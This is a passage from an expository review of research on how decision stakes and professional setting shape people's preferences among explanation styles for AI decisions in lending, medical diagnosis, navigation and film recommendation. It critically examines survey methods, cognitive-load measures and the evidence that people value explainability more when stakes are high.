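# How stakes and professional setting affect people's judgement of AI explanations in loans, medicine and driving

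## Kinds of explanation, cognitive load, stakes and professional setting

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system does. Lenders, hospitals and carmakers use systems that learn their rules from data, and even the engineers who build these systems often cannot follow how they reached a particular output. A bank's system may refuse a loan, a hospital's may suggest a diagnosis, and a car may brake for something its passenger has not seen. The people affected want to know why, and designers can offer them several kinds of explanation. Which kinds people value, and how much effort they take to understand, seem to vary with how serious the decision is and how much specialist knowledge it requires.

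### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for $25,000 to repair her roof. She earns $32,000 a year, has a credit score of 590, already owes $18,000 and started her present job eight months ago. The bank's AI system refuses the loan. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) distinguished six styles of explanation and presented them to 698 people in a survey. For this invented applicant, the six explanations would read roughly as follows.

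| Style | What the bank would write | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "We refused the loan because you earn $32,000, have a credit score of 590, owe $18,000, have been in your job for eight months and asked for $25,000." | None |
| Counterfactual | "We would have granted the loan if your credit score had been 640 or more." | Herself, as she might have been |
| Contrastive, with another person | "Another applicant received this loan. Her credit score was 660 and yours is 590." | Someone with the opposite outcome |
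| Contrastive, with one's own past | "We lent to you three years ago, when your credit score was 655. It is now 590." | Herself, when the outcome was different |
| Case-based, few shared features | "We also refused another applicant whose credit score was 590." | Someone with the same outcome, who may differ in everything else |
| Case-based, all features shared | "We also refused an applicant who earned $32,000, had a credit score of 590, owed $18,000, had been in the job for eight months and asked for $25,000." | Someone with the same outcome and the same profile |

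Two of these, the complete explanation and the last case-based one, give every factor. The other four give only one or two. Ahn and Alikhani compare the choice between short and full explanations to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics. A short explanation, in their comparison, satisfies only readers who already thought the chosen factor mattered. A full explanation probably includes the factor a reader cares about, but the reader has to find it in a longer text.

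A seventh style, the feature-based explanation, shows how much each input contributed to the output. In a loan experiment, Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, presented it as a bar chart using SHAP, a method that takes the difference between the model's output for one applicant and its average output, and divides it among the inputs. If the average output is a 30% chance of refusal and the output for one applicant is 75%, SHAP divides the difference of 45 percentage points among her inputs, with perhaps 20 for her credit score, 12 for her debts, 7 for the size of the loan, 4 for her income and 2 for her short time in the job. An input that favoured her would have a bar pointing the other way. Cau and Spano note that most empirical studies of AI decision support have used feature-based explanations. The chart shows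 which inputs mattered most, but not how far the applicant's credit score would have to rise for her to get the loan.

Explanations of the same style can also differ in form. Ahn and Alikhani's counterfactual is a sentence, whereas Cau and Spano's is a table of three altered applicants with the changed values highlighted. Two studies can disagree about "counterfactual explanations" because their participants read different things.

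The theoretical case for short, comparative explanations comes largely from one review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller 2017, usually cited by its 2019 journal date), which covered more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller concluded that explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why P happened wants to know why it happened instead of Q, usually the outcome they had expected. Miller also found that explanations are selective, since people rarely expect the whole cause of an event and are content with one or two selected causes. For example, to explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to mention the six legs and leave out the wings and eyes. Miller added that complete explanations impose too great a cognitive burden, and that laypeople could be expected to find contrastive ones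 more intuitive and more valuable. Miller inferred this last claim from everyday conversation and did not test it on people reading the output of AI systems.

### What an explanation costs to read

The burden Miller had in mind is cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the standard account of this concept from educational psychology. Working memory can hold only a few new items at a time, but people recall knowledge from long-term memory in ready-made pieces that take up hardly any room. Three kinds of load follow from this.

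Intrinsic load comes from the subject matter. If the bank explains that the new repayments would push the applicant's debt-to-income ratio over its limit, she has to think about the repayments, her other debts, her income and the limit all at once, because each affects the others. A loan officer who often works with that ratio takes it in as one item. Sweller and colleagues therefore argue that intrinsic load depends on both the complexity of the material and the reader's knowledge, and that measures of complexity that leave out the reader's knowledge are largely useless. A designer can change intrinsic load only by changing the content or by teaching the reader something first.

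Extraneous load comes from how information is presented. The bank might print the four figures on one page and their meanings on another, so that the applicant spends her effort turning pages. Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017), in *Development and Validation of Two Instruments*, count searching for information and having to ignore decorative material as extraneous load.

Germane load is effort that builds understanding, such as the applicant's effort to work out which debt to pay off first so that her next application succeeds. In 1998, Sweller and colleagues treated it as a third kind of load that replaced any extraneous load removed by a better design. On that view, total load should have stayed constant after such an improvement, but many experiments found that it fell. They now count only intrinsic and extraneous load towards the total, and use "germane" for the working memory that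 a person devotes to the intrinsic part.

Low effort is therefore an ambiguous result. An explanation can be easy to read because the designer laid it out well or because it contains very little.

### Measuring the effort

*Synthetic TLX* (2026) lists three ways to measure cognitive load: asking people, recording their bodies, and observing their performance. Asking is by far the easiest, and the simplest way to ask is with a single question. Klepsch and colleagues describe a common version, a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high" mental effort. Cau and Spano used a seven-point scale for how easy or difficult the task was. With only one question, a researcher cannot separate a real difference from noise in the answers, or tell whether a high rating came from a hard subject or a bad layout.

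Ahn and Alikhani measured each kind of cognitive load with one question. For intrinsic load, they asked how difficult the information was to understand; for extraneous load, how difficult it was to tell important from unimportant information; and for germane load, how far each explanation had enhanced the participant's understanding of the decision. The germane-load question is about a result, and participants who simply liked an explanation could be expected to give it a high score. Longer questionnaires reduce the noise but don't solve this problem. The 13-item scale in *Better together?*, a study of group work, also measures germane load by asking whether the activity improved the participant's knowledge. *Measuring cognitive load*, a study of medical students handing over patients, reports that in two earlier studies the answers to germane-load questions were consistent with one another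 but did not correlate with performance, which made the researchers doubt what they had measured.

In medicine, the term "cognitive load" covers even more. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), the cognitive load category includes questions on whether a bar chart is easy to interpret, whether the interface is frustrating, and whether the AI system is overwhelming.

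The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), developed for pilots of automated aircraft. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Researchers usually average them into one score from 0 to 100, which can hide changes in individual scales. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of people working with an optimisation algorithm, adding explanations significantly lowered mental demand and effort but did not significantly change the overall score. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (2025), a review for researchers in human–computer interaction, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues add that a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than a score of 60, because ratings do not rise linearly with load. They also cite two groups of participants who scored 12 and 14.8 while only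 waiting. None of the six scales corresponds to intrinsic, extraneous or germane load.

Decision time seems more objective because it doesn't require people to introspect, but opposite states of mind can produce the same time. A loan officer who decides in five seconds may have understood the explanation at once or skipped it, and one who takes a minute may be confused or careful. According to Babaei and colleagues, people also respond to a heavier task by working harder or lowering their goals, so their performance can hold steady while the strain rises.

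Eye-tracking records how people read an explanation. According to *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), wider pupils indicate more effort, longer fixations indicate difficulty at the point of gaze, and frequent jumps of the eye indicate searching or re-reading. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* points out that eye-tracking can also show whether a doctor goes back to the X-ray after reading what the AI system found in it, which neither a questionnaire nor the final diagnosis can show. Gaze data and questionnaire answers may not agree. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive-care doctors with tracking glasses in a simulated ward and found no correlation between how useful the doctors rated an explanation and how often they looked at it, though a study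 that small could have missed a modest correlation. Looking at an explanation also doesn't mean understanding it, and Klepsch and colleagues stress that pupil size reveals neither what caused the effort nor which kind of load it was.

### Stakes, and what usually comes with them

Stakes are how much a person stands to gain or lose from a decision, either as that person perceives it or as an experimenter sets it. Perceived and set stakes can differ greatly. Ahn and Alikhani asked participants whether the decision in an imagined scenario had significant consequences, so participants had to imagine the loss and risked nothing themselves. Cau and Spano called their loan task high-stakes because they paid a bonus for each correct decision, but participants risked only a small sum, and no one's home depended on their decisions.

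High-stakes decisions often also involve time pressure, bad news or scarce resources. Any of these might change what people want from an explanation, so their effects need to be separated from the effect of stakes.

Time pressure is the easiest factor to separate from stakes. A patient with a month to choose between surgery and tablets faces high stakes with plenty of time, while a driver with two seconds to pick a lane has almost no time, even though the wrong lane may add only five minutes to the trip. Time pressure may also affect cognitive load independently of stakes. *Measuring cognitive load* hypothesizes that an acutely ill patient raises intrinsic load by reducing the time available to think.

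When a resource is scarce, such as the last bed in an intensive-care unit, giving it to one person means another goes without. A diagnosis can matter just as much to a patient, but giving it doesn't deprive anyone else of one. Comparison with another patient may feel quite different in the two cases.

Whether an outcome is unfavourable is also separate from how high the stakes are, because granting a mortgage is as weighty a decision as refusing one. But people may be more willing to ask for reasons after a refusal. Ahn and Alikhani wrote a favourable and an unfavourable version of their medical scenario but only a refusal for their loan scenario, so their loan results cannot separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of disappointment.

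### Who is reading

"Professional setting" has two senses in this literature. It can mean that a decision takes specialist knowledge to follow, whoever is reading about it. Ahn and Alikhani use the phrase this way, and their readers were laypeople. It can also mean that the reader is a specialist at work. A report on a patient's risk of a heart attack is professional in the first sense when the patient reads it, and in both senses when a cardiologist reads it on the ward. The intrinsic load is high for the patient and much lower for the cardiologist, so a finding about one gives little guidance on the other and may even be misleading. *The evolution of cognitive load theory and its application to medical education* describes an "expertise reversal effect", in which support that helps novices stops helping, or does harm, as they become proficient.

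Readers also differ in what they can do with an explanation. Someone or something else makes the decision about a loan applicant or a patient, and an explanation can help them contest the outcome, accept it or change it next time. Loan officers and doctors make decisions with AI advice and need to know whether to follow it. Their typical error is overreliance, which means following the advice when it is wrong. A self-driving car has usually acted before the person inside receives any explanation, so that person can only stay calm or, in some cars, take the wheel. A person's position is also separate from their expertise. Cau and Spano, for example, had 288 people recruited online play the loan officer.

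For all three readers, researchers can ask which explanation people prefer, whether they understand the decision better, and whether they then act well. Good results on one of these do not guarantee good results on the others. In Cau and Spano's experiment, participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand but made more accurate loan decisions with them. Researchers can measure understanding by asking people how well they understand or by testing them, and Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge that they only asked. Preference might also mislead in the opposite direction because, according to Miller, a designer who wants users to trust a system may do better with a convincing explanation than with the true one.

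How to judge whether someone acted well also depends on their role. An experimenter can check a loan officer's decision against the loan's known outcome. The applicant doesn't decide on the loan, so the comparable test for her would be whether she later corrects an error in her file, pays down the right debt or gives up on a loan she could not have repaid.

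## One survey across loans, medicine, driving and film recommendations

Most researchers who test explanations work in one field at a time. If a loan study and a medical study disagree, the cause may be the field, the wording of the explanations, the questions or the participants. To reduce this uncertainty, Ahn and Alikhani, with Yu-Ru Lin and Eunjeong Cheon, gave one pool of participants the same six explanation styles and the same questions, and changed only the decision. Every participant took the position of the person the decision was about: a loan applicant, a patient, a driver or a viewer looking for a film. The results therefore show what people prefer and how well they think they understand, but not whether an explanation would help anyone act well.

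The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, in three rounds between January and April 2022. They reserved one round for people aged 55 and over, who are scarce on such sites. They kept 698 of the 839 participants, or about 116 for each decision. They dropped people who left questions unanswered, hardly changed the order in which the survey first listed the explanations, or gave the same ranking for all five qualities. The last rule removes careless participants, but it also removes anyone who sincerely ranked the explanations the same way on every quality, so the five qualities may look more distinct in the data than they are in people's minds.

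The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized differences between decisions, so the survey could have missed smaller ones. Participants also answered before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. At that time, few people had had an AI system explain anything to them in full sentences.

### Six decisions

Each participant read about one randomly assigned decision. The table lists all six decisions, with their intended levels of stakes, expertise and urgency. "Expertise" means the specialist knowledge a layperson would need to follow the decision.

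| Scenario | What the AI system reported | Outcome | Stakes | Expertise | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | The bank has rejected your application | Unwelcome | High | Medium | High |
| Bad diagnosis | You are at risk of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) and should see your doctor | Unwelcome | High | High | High |
| Good diagnosis | Your dizziness and chest pain were temporary and no disease lies behind them | Welcome | Medium | High | Medium |
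| Delay on the road | You will arrive 20 minutes later than usual, on the way to an important meeting | Unwelcome | Medium | Medium | High |
| Disliked films | You might like these dramas (you prefer science fiction and action) | Unwelcome | Low | Low | Low |
| Liked films | You might like these science fiction films (your favourites) | Welcome | Low | Low | Low |

Ahn and colleagues list "autonomous driving" among the fields they studied, but their driving scenario is about a navigation app. The driver still controls the car, and the worst that can happen is a late arrival. The preferences of a driver delayed by a snowplough are poor evidence of what a passenger would prefer when a car brakes by itself for no visible reason.

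Participants rated the stakes, expertise and urgency of their own scenario from 1 to 5. The researchers compared pairs of groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks both groups' answers together and checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher. Participants rated the refused loan, the bad diagnosis and the delay as more serious and more urgent than either film scenario, and both diagnoses as requiring more professional knowledge. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than once in a thousand tries.

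All of those tests compare a film scenario with another scenario. The researchers report none between the loan, the bad diagnosis and the delay, so the survey separates serious decisions from trivial ones but doesn't show how the serious ones rank. They planned the delay as a medium-stakes decision but group it with the high-stakes ones when they discuss the results.

### Motivation, opportunity and ability

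Before seeing any explanation, participants answered three questions about their readiness to look into the decision. The questions come from the motivation, opportunity and ability model, which began in advertising research. In *Enhancing and Measuring Consumers' Motivation, Opportunity, and Ability to Process Brand Information*, MacInnis, Moorman and Jaworski (1991) wanted to explain why consumers study some advertisements closely and ignore others. They defined motivation as the consumer's desire or readiness to process information about the brand. Opportunity is high when neither distraction nor a short exposure limits the consumer's attention to that information. Ability is skill in interpreting it, which depends on what the consumer already knows. Researchers have since applied the model to AI, for example in *Psychological responses and cognitive mechanisms of university teachers in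 using generative AI*.

Ahn and colleagues asked participants to rate one statement for each part of the model on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements were that they felt it necessary to "deliberately think and investigate the rationale behind the decision" (motivation), that they had enough time to do so (opportunity), and that they had the domain knowledge to understand the information about themselves (ability).

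The answers to each question varied with a different feature of the decision. People who imagined the refused loan or the bad diagnosis were more motivated to investigate than those who imagined film recommendations. People in both medical scenarios felt less able to make sense of the information than those in almost all the other scenarios. People facing the delay tended to feel they had less opportunity to think it over.

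Two of these links are nearly tautological. The opportunity statement is about time, and the researchers wrote the delay scenario as a decision with little time. The ability statement is about domain knowledge, and they wrote the diagnosis scenarios as decisions that require it. The link between stakes and motivation is more informative, because a person could well believe that a decision matters and still see no need to examine the reasons for it. Participants felt they lacked the necessary knowledge after good medical news as well as bad, so disappointment cannot fully explain the ability result.

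Someone with a bad diagnosis is thus more eager than a film viewer to investigate, but less able to. MacInnis and colleagues stressed that closer processing makes attitudes stronger and longer-lasting, but not necessarily more favourable, so the model doesn't imply that such a person will value an explanation highly. Similarly, a loan applicant who studies her refusal carefully may end up more firmly convinced that it was unfair.

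They also thought that a good advertisement could raise all three qualities while people were looking at it. Rhetorical questions could increase motivation, longer or repeated messages opportunity, and concrete examples and analogies ability. An explanation might do the same, for instance by telling a patient what a cholesterol reading means. Ahn and colleagues asked their three questions only beforehand, so they could not tell whether any of the six styles had that effect.

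Motivation, opportunity and ability may also depend on one another. *Exploring the influencing factors of academic doctoral students' academic innovation behavior*, another recent application of the model, cites evidence that ability and opportunity affect how far motivation turns into action. If so, motivation should matter little for a patient who cannot understand the medical terms. Ahn and colleagues report separate effects for the three qualities, but none for their combinations. They also measured each quality with a single question, which is a weak basis for such fine distinctions. In 1991, MacInnis and colleagues considered the available measures of all three poorly developed.

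### Harder to read, better for understanding

Participants then saw all six explanations of their decision in random order. They compared the six on extraneous load (presentation) and germane load (understanding). They rated intrinsic load only once, for all six together, so the survey cannot show whether it differed between styles.

The complete explanation and the case-based one with all features shared, which both give every factor, scored worst on presentation. The counterfactual, the shortest of the six, did relatively well. But participants rated the complete explanation above the other five for understanding. The researchers tested these differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two scores from the same person. Chance alone would again produce differences this large less than once in a thousand tries.

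Miller had expected people to find complete explanations burdensome and to prefer contrastive ones. The survey's participants did find complete explanations burdensome, but they still felt they understood the decision best after reading them. They rated the counterfactual explanation second from last for understandability. Making the important point easy to find was not enough to make people feel they understood why the decision was made.

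The complete explanation of the refused loan is 62 words long, and the counterfactual is 19. Someone who prefers 62 words to 19 may not prefer 600 to 19, and a bank whose system uses two hundred inputs could not list them all in a sentence. The survey supports giving people every factor when there are about eight, but it does not show how many factors it would take for people to stop preferring a complete explanation.

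The answers are also relative. Moving one explanation up a place moves another down, so the average place is always three and a half. "No explanation" was not among the choices, so someone who found all six explanations useless still had to put one first. The complete explanation's top place could therefore mean that people found it good or only that they found it less bad than the rest. A style can also drop in one scenario without anyone thinking less of it, because another has become more attractive.

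### Which explanation people preferred

Besides load, participants ranked the explanations on five qualities: whether each was sufficiently detailed and complete, whether it helped them understand why the AI system had reached its decision, whether it helped them see what to do, whether they would be willing to act on the system's advice, and their overall preference. Across all six scenarios combined, the complete explanation came first on every quality and the case-based explanation with few shared features came last. The other case-based style came second from last for trust and usefulness.

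The researchers told participants that the AI system was reliable and accurate. This removed one of the main reasons to want an explanation, which is to check whether the system has made a mistake. An applicant who suspects that the bank mixed up her file with someone else's might value a full list of factors more than these participants did, since she could check each entry.

The ranking of the explanations changed with the scenario. For the refused loan, participants favoured the counterfactual and the contrast with another person, and liked the complete explanation less than participants in other scenarios did. For the bad diagnosis, the contrast with another person scored about as well as the complete explanation. This contrast cited the patient's high cholesterol and high blood pressure, and compared her with a user who was not at risk. For the delay on the road, the contrast with the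 driver's own past scored as well as the complete explanation. This contrast attributed the delay to heavy snow the night before, and included the fact that the driver's usual punctual trips took place without snow and in good traffic.

Ahn and colleagues infer that contrasts with a person's own past suit urgent situations, and that counterfactuals and contrasts with another person suit decisions that people either win or lose. In their discussion, they say the opposite, that contrastive explanations were less effective in time-sensitive situations and in comparisons between winning and losing. Their reported results fit the first claim.

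A simpler account, without urgency or stakes, starts from Miller's point that people ask why an outcome happened instead of the one they expected. The navigation app's message already includes such a comparison, because it gives a delay of 20 minutes compared with *usual*, and the contrast with one's past explains that difference. A refused applicant naturally compares refusal with approval, as do both of the leading explanation styles for the loan. A patient compares being at risk with being healthy. On this reading, Miller was right that people value a contrast when it answers the question they had in mind, but wrong to expect contrast to beat completeness everywhere.

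The wording of the loan explanations may be another reason for the result. The applicant in this scenario has never paid late, has a credit score of 750, which the explanation calls good, and keeps $20,000 in her account, but she is unemployed and has no income. The counterfactual and both contrasts go straight to her job and income. The complete explanation goes through her good record before it reaches her unemployment, and it ends by mentioning that she is a single woman who pays rent. A reader could easily take that as an admission that the bank had counted her sex and marital status against her, which US law forbids. Participants may have marked down the complete explanation because of its particular contents, and might have been happier with a full list of financial factors.

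The case-based explanation with few shared features is more seriously flawed because it omits employment, the one fact that explains the refusal. It describes another rejected customer who had a credit score 150 points lower, had slightly more credit and was single. No reader should have ranked it highly, even one who likes explanations based on similar cases. To test the style fairly, the researchers needed to choose a rejected customer who was also out of work.

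### What participants wrote

Participants also explained their rankings in their own words, and about three-quarters of them mentioned a general property of the explanations. "Easy" was the most common word, with 126 uses, followed by "clear" with 66. "Detailed" appeared only 34 times, even though participants preferred the longest explanation. Those who liked the complete version wrote that it covered every aspect and let them form a big picture, whereas those who liked the contrastive styles and the counterfactual praised them as brief and exact about what to improve. Some participants found the counterfactual and the contrast with another person actionable, and one wrote of being able to "take away something from and apply it to my life".

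In 135 comments, people justified their choice by naming a factor they considered decisive or irrelevant. In the loan group, employment and annual income came up 17 times each. One participant wrote, "Income matters," and another wrote that unemployment was the most critical problem and no other reason counted. In the film groups, people mentioned browsing history 53 times. The medical groups made far fewer such comments. Blood pressure, for example, came up only five times across both medical groups.

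These comments fit the researchers' idea that a short explanation satisfies people who already believed in the factor it names. Most adults have a theory of why banks refuse loans, so an explanation that confirms it feels right. Few know enough about acute coronary syndrome to tell easily whether the one or two factors named are the right ones. That would explain why short explanations did better for the loan than for the good diagnosis. But an explanation that agrees with a false belief would please its reader just as much. If the bank had refused the loan mainly because of an error in the applicant's credit file, a sentence about her missing income would still have seemed convincing.

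By contrast, some participants found personal details such as sex, age and marital status irrelevant or intrusive. The film groups made 27 such complaints and the loan group made five. One participant said that demographics and comparisons raised "questions of profiling". People may tolerate more intrusion when more is at stake, or they may only see less reason for a streaming service to use their marital status.

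Seventy-seven participants commented on comparison itself, and their opinions differed. The table sorts the main opinions and shows how the people who held them ranked the styles.

| Opinion | People | First choice | Second choice | Place of the complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes all comparisons | 13 | Complete | Contrast with own past | 1st |
| Dislikes comparison with others | 14 | Counterfactual | Contrast with own past | 4th |
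| Dislikes comparison with similar people | 14 | Complete | Contrast with another person | 1st |
| Likes comparison with typical or similar people | 17 | Case-based, all features shared | Case-based, few shared features | 3rd |
| Likes comparison with people who had the opposite outcome | 6 | Contrast with another person | Counterfactual | 3rd |
| Likes comparison with own past | 4 | Contrast with own past | Complete | 2nd |

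The groups are tiny, but their first choices match their stated opinions, which is some evidence that participants read the explanations and ranked them deliberately. The match is imperfect, since the 14 people who disliked comparison with others still ranked the contrast with another person third, above the complete explanation, which compares them with nobody. The 17 who welcomed comparison with similar people ranked both case-based styles highest, although every other group in the table ranked the one with few shared features last. An average over all participants hides this minority's preference.

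In their comments, six people asked that explanations not sound "cold or sarcastic", and eight wanted more numbers. Four thought AI systems should do less explaining of this kind or leave it to experts, and one of them would have accepted an AI system that said only whether to go to a doctor.

### From scenario to preference

Ahn and colleagues used structural equation modelling to study how all these factors work together. This method fits several regressions at once, and the outcome of one can be an input to another. In their model, a person's age, sex and education can influence how that person usually makes decisions, which can influence motivation, opportunity and ability. The scenario can also influence those three, as well as cognitive load. Any of these factors can then influence whether the person likes a given explanation. The researchers built one model for each style and counted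 participants as liking a style if they ranked it first or second.

A standardised coefficient measures the strength of each link, or path. A path of 0.18 from A to B means that when A rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the values spread), B tends to rise by 0.18 of its own standard deviation, if the other variables in the model stay the same. When A affects B and B affects C, the indirect effect of A on C through B is the product of the two coefficients.

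The path from the good diagnosis scenario to intrinsic load is 0.18, and the path from intrinsic load to overall preference for the counterfactual is 0.06, so the indirect effect is 0.18 × 0.06, or about 0.01. The same calculation gives 0.11 × 0.06, or about 0.007, for the bad diagnosis and 0.17 × 0.06, or about 0.01, for the delay.

These numbers are very small. Each participant could place two of the six styles in the top two, so on average each style was there for one participant in three. From that baseline, an indirect effect of 0.01, converted from standard deviations, would raise the share of people who liked the counterfactual by a little over one percentage point, or one or two people in a group of 116. Ahn and colleagues write that high-stakes contexts made people value counterfactuals because of their high intrinsic load, but that mechanism, if it exists, is too weak to matter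 to a designer.

There is also reason to doubt the mechanism. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so differences in load between scenarios are probably an effect of the scenarios. But they did not assign load at random, so the path from load to preference is only a correlation. People who found the material difficult may have differed in other ways that affected which explanations they preferred. The correlation also only just passes the usual threshold, which one in twenty tests would pass by chance if there were no real effect, and the six models together contain dozens of paths. The researchers tightened the threshold for their comparisons between pairs of styles but describe no such adjustment for the paths.

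The largest and most consistent paths run from germane load to the five qualities, with coefficients of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 in all six models, and the researchers call germane load the most impactful factor. But their germane-load question is nearly the same as their question about one of the five qualities, whether the explanation helped people understand the decision, so the answers naturally correlate. Germane load would also correlate with the other four qualities if people who like an explanation tend to rate it highly on everything.

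The intrinsic load measure has a different flaw, in that it is unclear whether a high score means more load or less. Participants rated how difficult the information was, so a high score should mean high load. The researchers nevertheless describe high scores as more manageable, and conclude from averages above 3.5 in all six scenarios that participants could cope with the material. But when they interpret the paths, they take high scores to mean high load.

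Neither reading fits all the ratings. If high values mean difficulty, the high ratings for the diagnoses make sense, but participants also found it fairly difficult to understand why a streaming service had suggested a science fiction film. If high values mean ease, the film ratings make sense, but participants found the diagnoses easier to follow than the film recommendations, even though they had just said they lacked the knowledge to follow the diagnoses. The direction of the effect in the worked example also depends on the reading. If high values mean ease, people like counterfactuals slightly more when the subject is easy. The researchers are also inconsistent about which scenarios are high in intrinsic load, naming the loan and the two diagnoses in one place and the two diagnoses and the delay in another.

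Ahn and colleagues also write that people valued counterfactuals more when they felt more able to understand the information. But the coefficients beside that sentence are negative (−0.09 for understandability and −0.07 for sufficient detail), which would mean that people who felt *less* able valued them more. Either the sentence or the signs must be wrong, and which one it is determines whether the result supports giving counterfactuals to patients who feel lost or to those who feel confident.

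Several direct effects of scenario on preference are easier to interpret. When the decision was a refused loan, participants favoured the counterfactual more on four of the five qualities, and they were less favourable to the case-based explanation with all features shared. They found the complete explanation more understandable in both medical scenarios, and more educated participants found it more understandable in general. The contrast with one's own past seemed less sufficient to participants when the diagnosis was good. This suggests that laypeople want a fuller explanation when they would need specialist knowledge to follow a decision, which fits their reluctance in the comments to pick out single medical factors.

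### High stakes or bad news

Stakes never vary alone in this survey, so high stakes may not explain the results for the loan and the bad diagnosis. Both of these high-stakes decisions are also urgent and unwelcome. The good and bad diagnoses concern the same symptoms and require the same expertise, but the bad one is more serious, more urgent and more disappointing. If people wanted a contrast with another patient only after the bad diagnosis, any of these three differences could be responsible.

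The two film scenarios offer the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the quality of the recommendations. The researchers rated stakes, expertise and urgency as low in both. In the path model, the disliked films have a direct effect of 0.12 on preference for the contrast with one's own past, or 12 to 15 percentage points by the same conversion as before. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to low stakes, but the liked films had equally low stakes. The liked films are also the only scenario missing from all six path diagrams, which suggests that they are the baseline for the others. If so, the effect must come from a difference between the disliked and liked films, and disappointment is the obvious candidate.

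Bad news alone can apparently change which explanation people want, even when almost nothing depends on the decision. Outside the survey, *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) supports this. It covered targeted advertising and loan applications, and reported that users did not care for counterfactual explanations unless the outcome had been negative. The loan applicants in the survey by Ahn and colleagues may therefore have liked the counterfactual because the bank had turned them down, and might have liked it just as much if they had been refused only $200. A researcher could test this by describing one loan in eight versions, varying whether it was granted or refused, small or large, and needed today or next year.

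## Whether higher stakes make people want explanations more

In the survey of six decisions, the high-stakes scenarios were also urgent and brought bad news. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to isolate the effect of stakes. In seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, they described decisions by AI systems and asked how important it was that each system be explainable, meaning that someone could explain its decisions in non-technical terms. They did not say how the decisions turned out, so disappointment could not influence the answers. They showed no explanations, so the studies measure how much people want explanations, not which style they prefer.

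### Twenty uses of AI

In the first study, 170 Americans each read about twenty real uses of AI, from sorting photographs to diagnosing disease. They rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Half the participants read that the system only advised a person, and half read that it decided on the person's behalf. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

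Nussberger and colleagues repeated the study with samples that matched the US and UK populations in age, sex and ethnicity. Nine people who did not know the hypotheses sorted the uses into low, medium and high stakes. Compared with low-stakes uses, participants in both countries rated explainability about 0.9 points higher for medium-stakes uses and about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses.

These are large differences on a five-point scale, but a parole hearing differs from a photo album in much more than its stakes. For example, a public authority holds the hearing, and the prisoner may want to appeal. The effect of stakes is also hard to separate from that of scarcity, because almost every use that rationed something scarce was high-stakes and none was low-stakes.

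### Changing only the stakes

To separate the effects of stakes and scarcity, Nussberger and colleagues wrote four versions of each of five decisions: who gets a flu vaccine, whom rescuers help first after a hurricane, which insurance claims to pay, whom to hire, and which standby passengers get a seat. In the vaccine scenario, the flu was either mild or deadly and the vaccine supply was either ample or very limited. None of the five decisions concerns loans or driving, and the only medical one is about allocating vaccines, not diagnosis.

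Eighty-four people rated all the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated explainability 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce. The two effects added up, so ratings were about 1.3 points higher when both were true than when neither was. This is the best evidence that stakes themselves make people want explanations more, but the sample was small, and 36 of the 120 people recruited had failed the comprehension questions.

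An older experiment gives some reason to doubt that explanations matter more when the stakes are higher. Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, described AI systems that planned meals or set prison sentences, either alone or as an aid to a chef or a judge. In half of the scenarios, people could examine the system and understand exactly why it had made a decision, and in the other half they could not. Each of 320 participants rated one meal-planning scenario and one sentencing scenario. On a four-point scale of trustworthiness, explainable systems averaged 2.4 and unexplainable ones 2.1, while meal planning averaged 2.4 and sentencing 2.0. The interaction between explainability and type of decision was not significant, so the experiment provides no good evidence that explainability increased trust more for prison sentences than for meal plans.

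One of their participants did think explanations should matter more when the stakes are higher, writing that an unexplained taco "isn't nearly as bad" as an unexplained life sentence. Most people might agree if asked. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had 150 Americans rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly various qualities affected their trust in AI for high-stakes and low-stakes uses. The participants' own examples of high-stakes uses were mostly medical, though cars were also common, and their low-stakes examples were films and restaurants. A clear explanation scored 0.80 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and accuracy 0.65 points higher, though the margins of error overlap. More than half of the participants called easily understandable explanations essential or very desirable for self-driving cars and for kidney allocation.

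Keswani and colleagues asked people to compare high and low stakes directly, whereas Ashoori and Weisz inferred the effect from ratings of separate scenarios. People may believe that explanations matter more when stakes are high, but this belief may not much affect how they judge a particular system.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

Some of the most accurate AI systems are too complex for anyone to explain, so a hospital or bank may have to give up some accuracy to get an explanation. Nussberger and colleagues presented this choice to 112 people as a slider, which ran from a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one with the opposite qualities. On average, participants placed the slider 0.36 points from the middle, on the side of accuracy. High stakes moved it another 0.42 points towards accuracy, and scarcity moved it 0.30.

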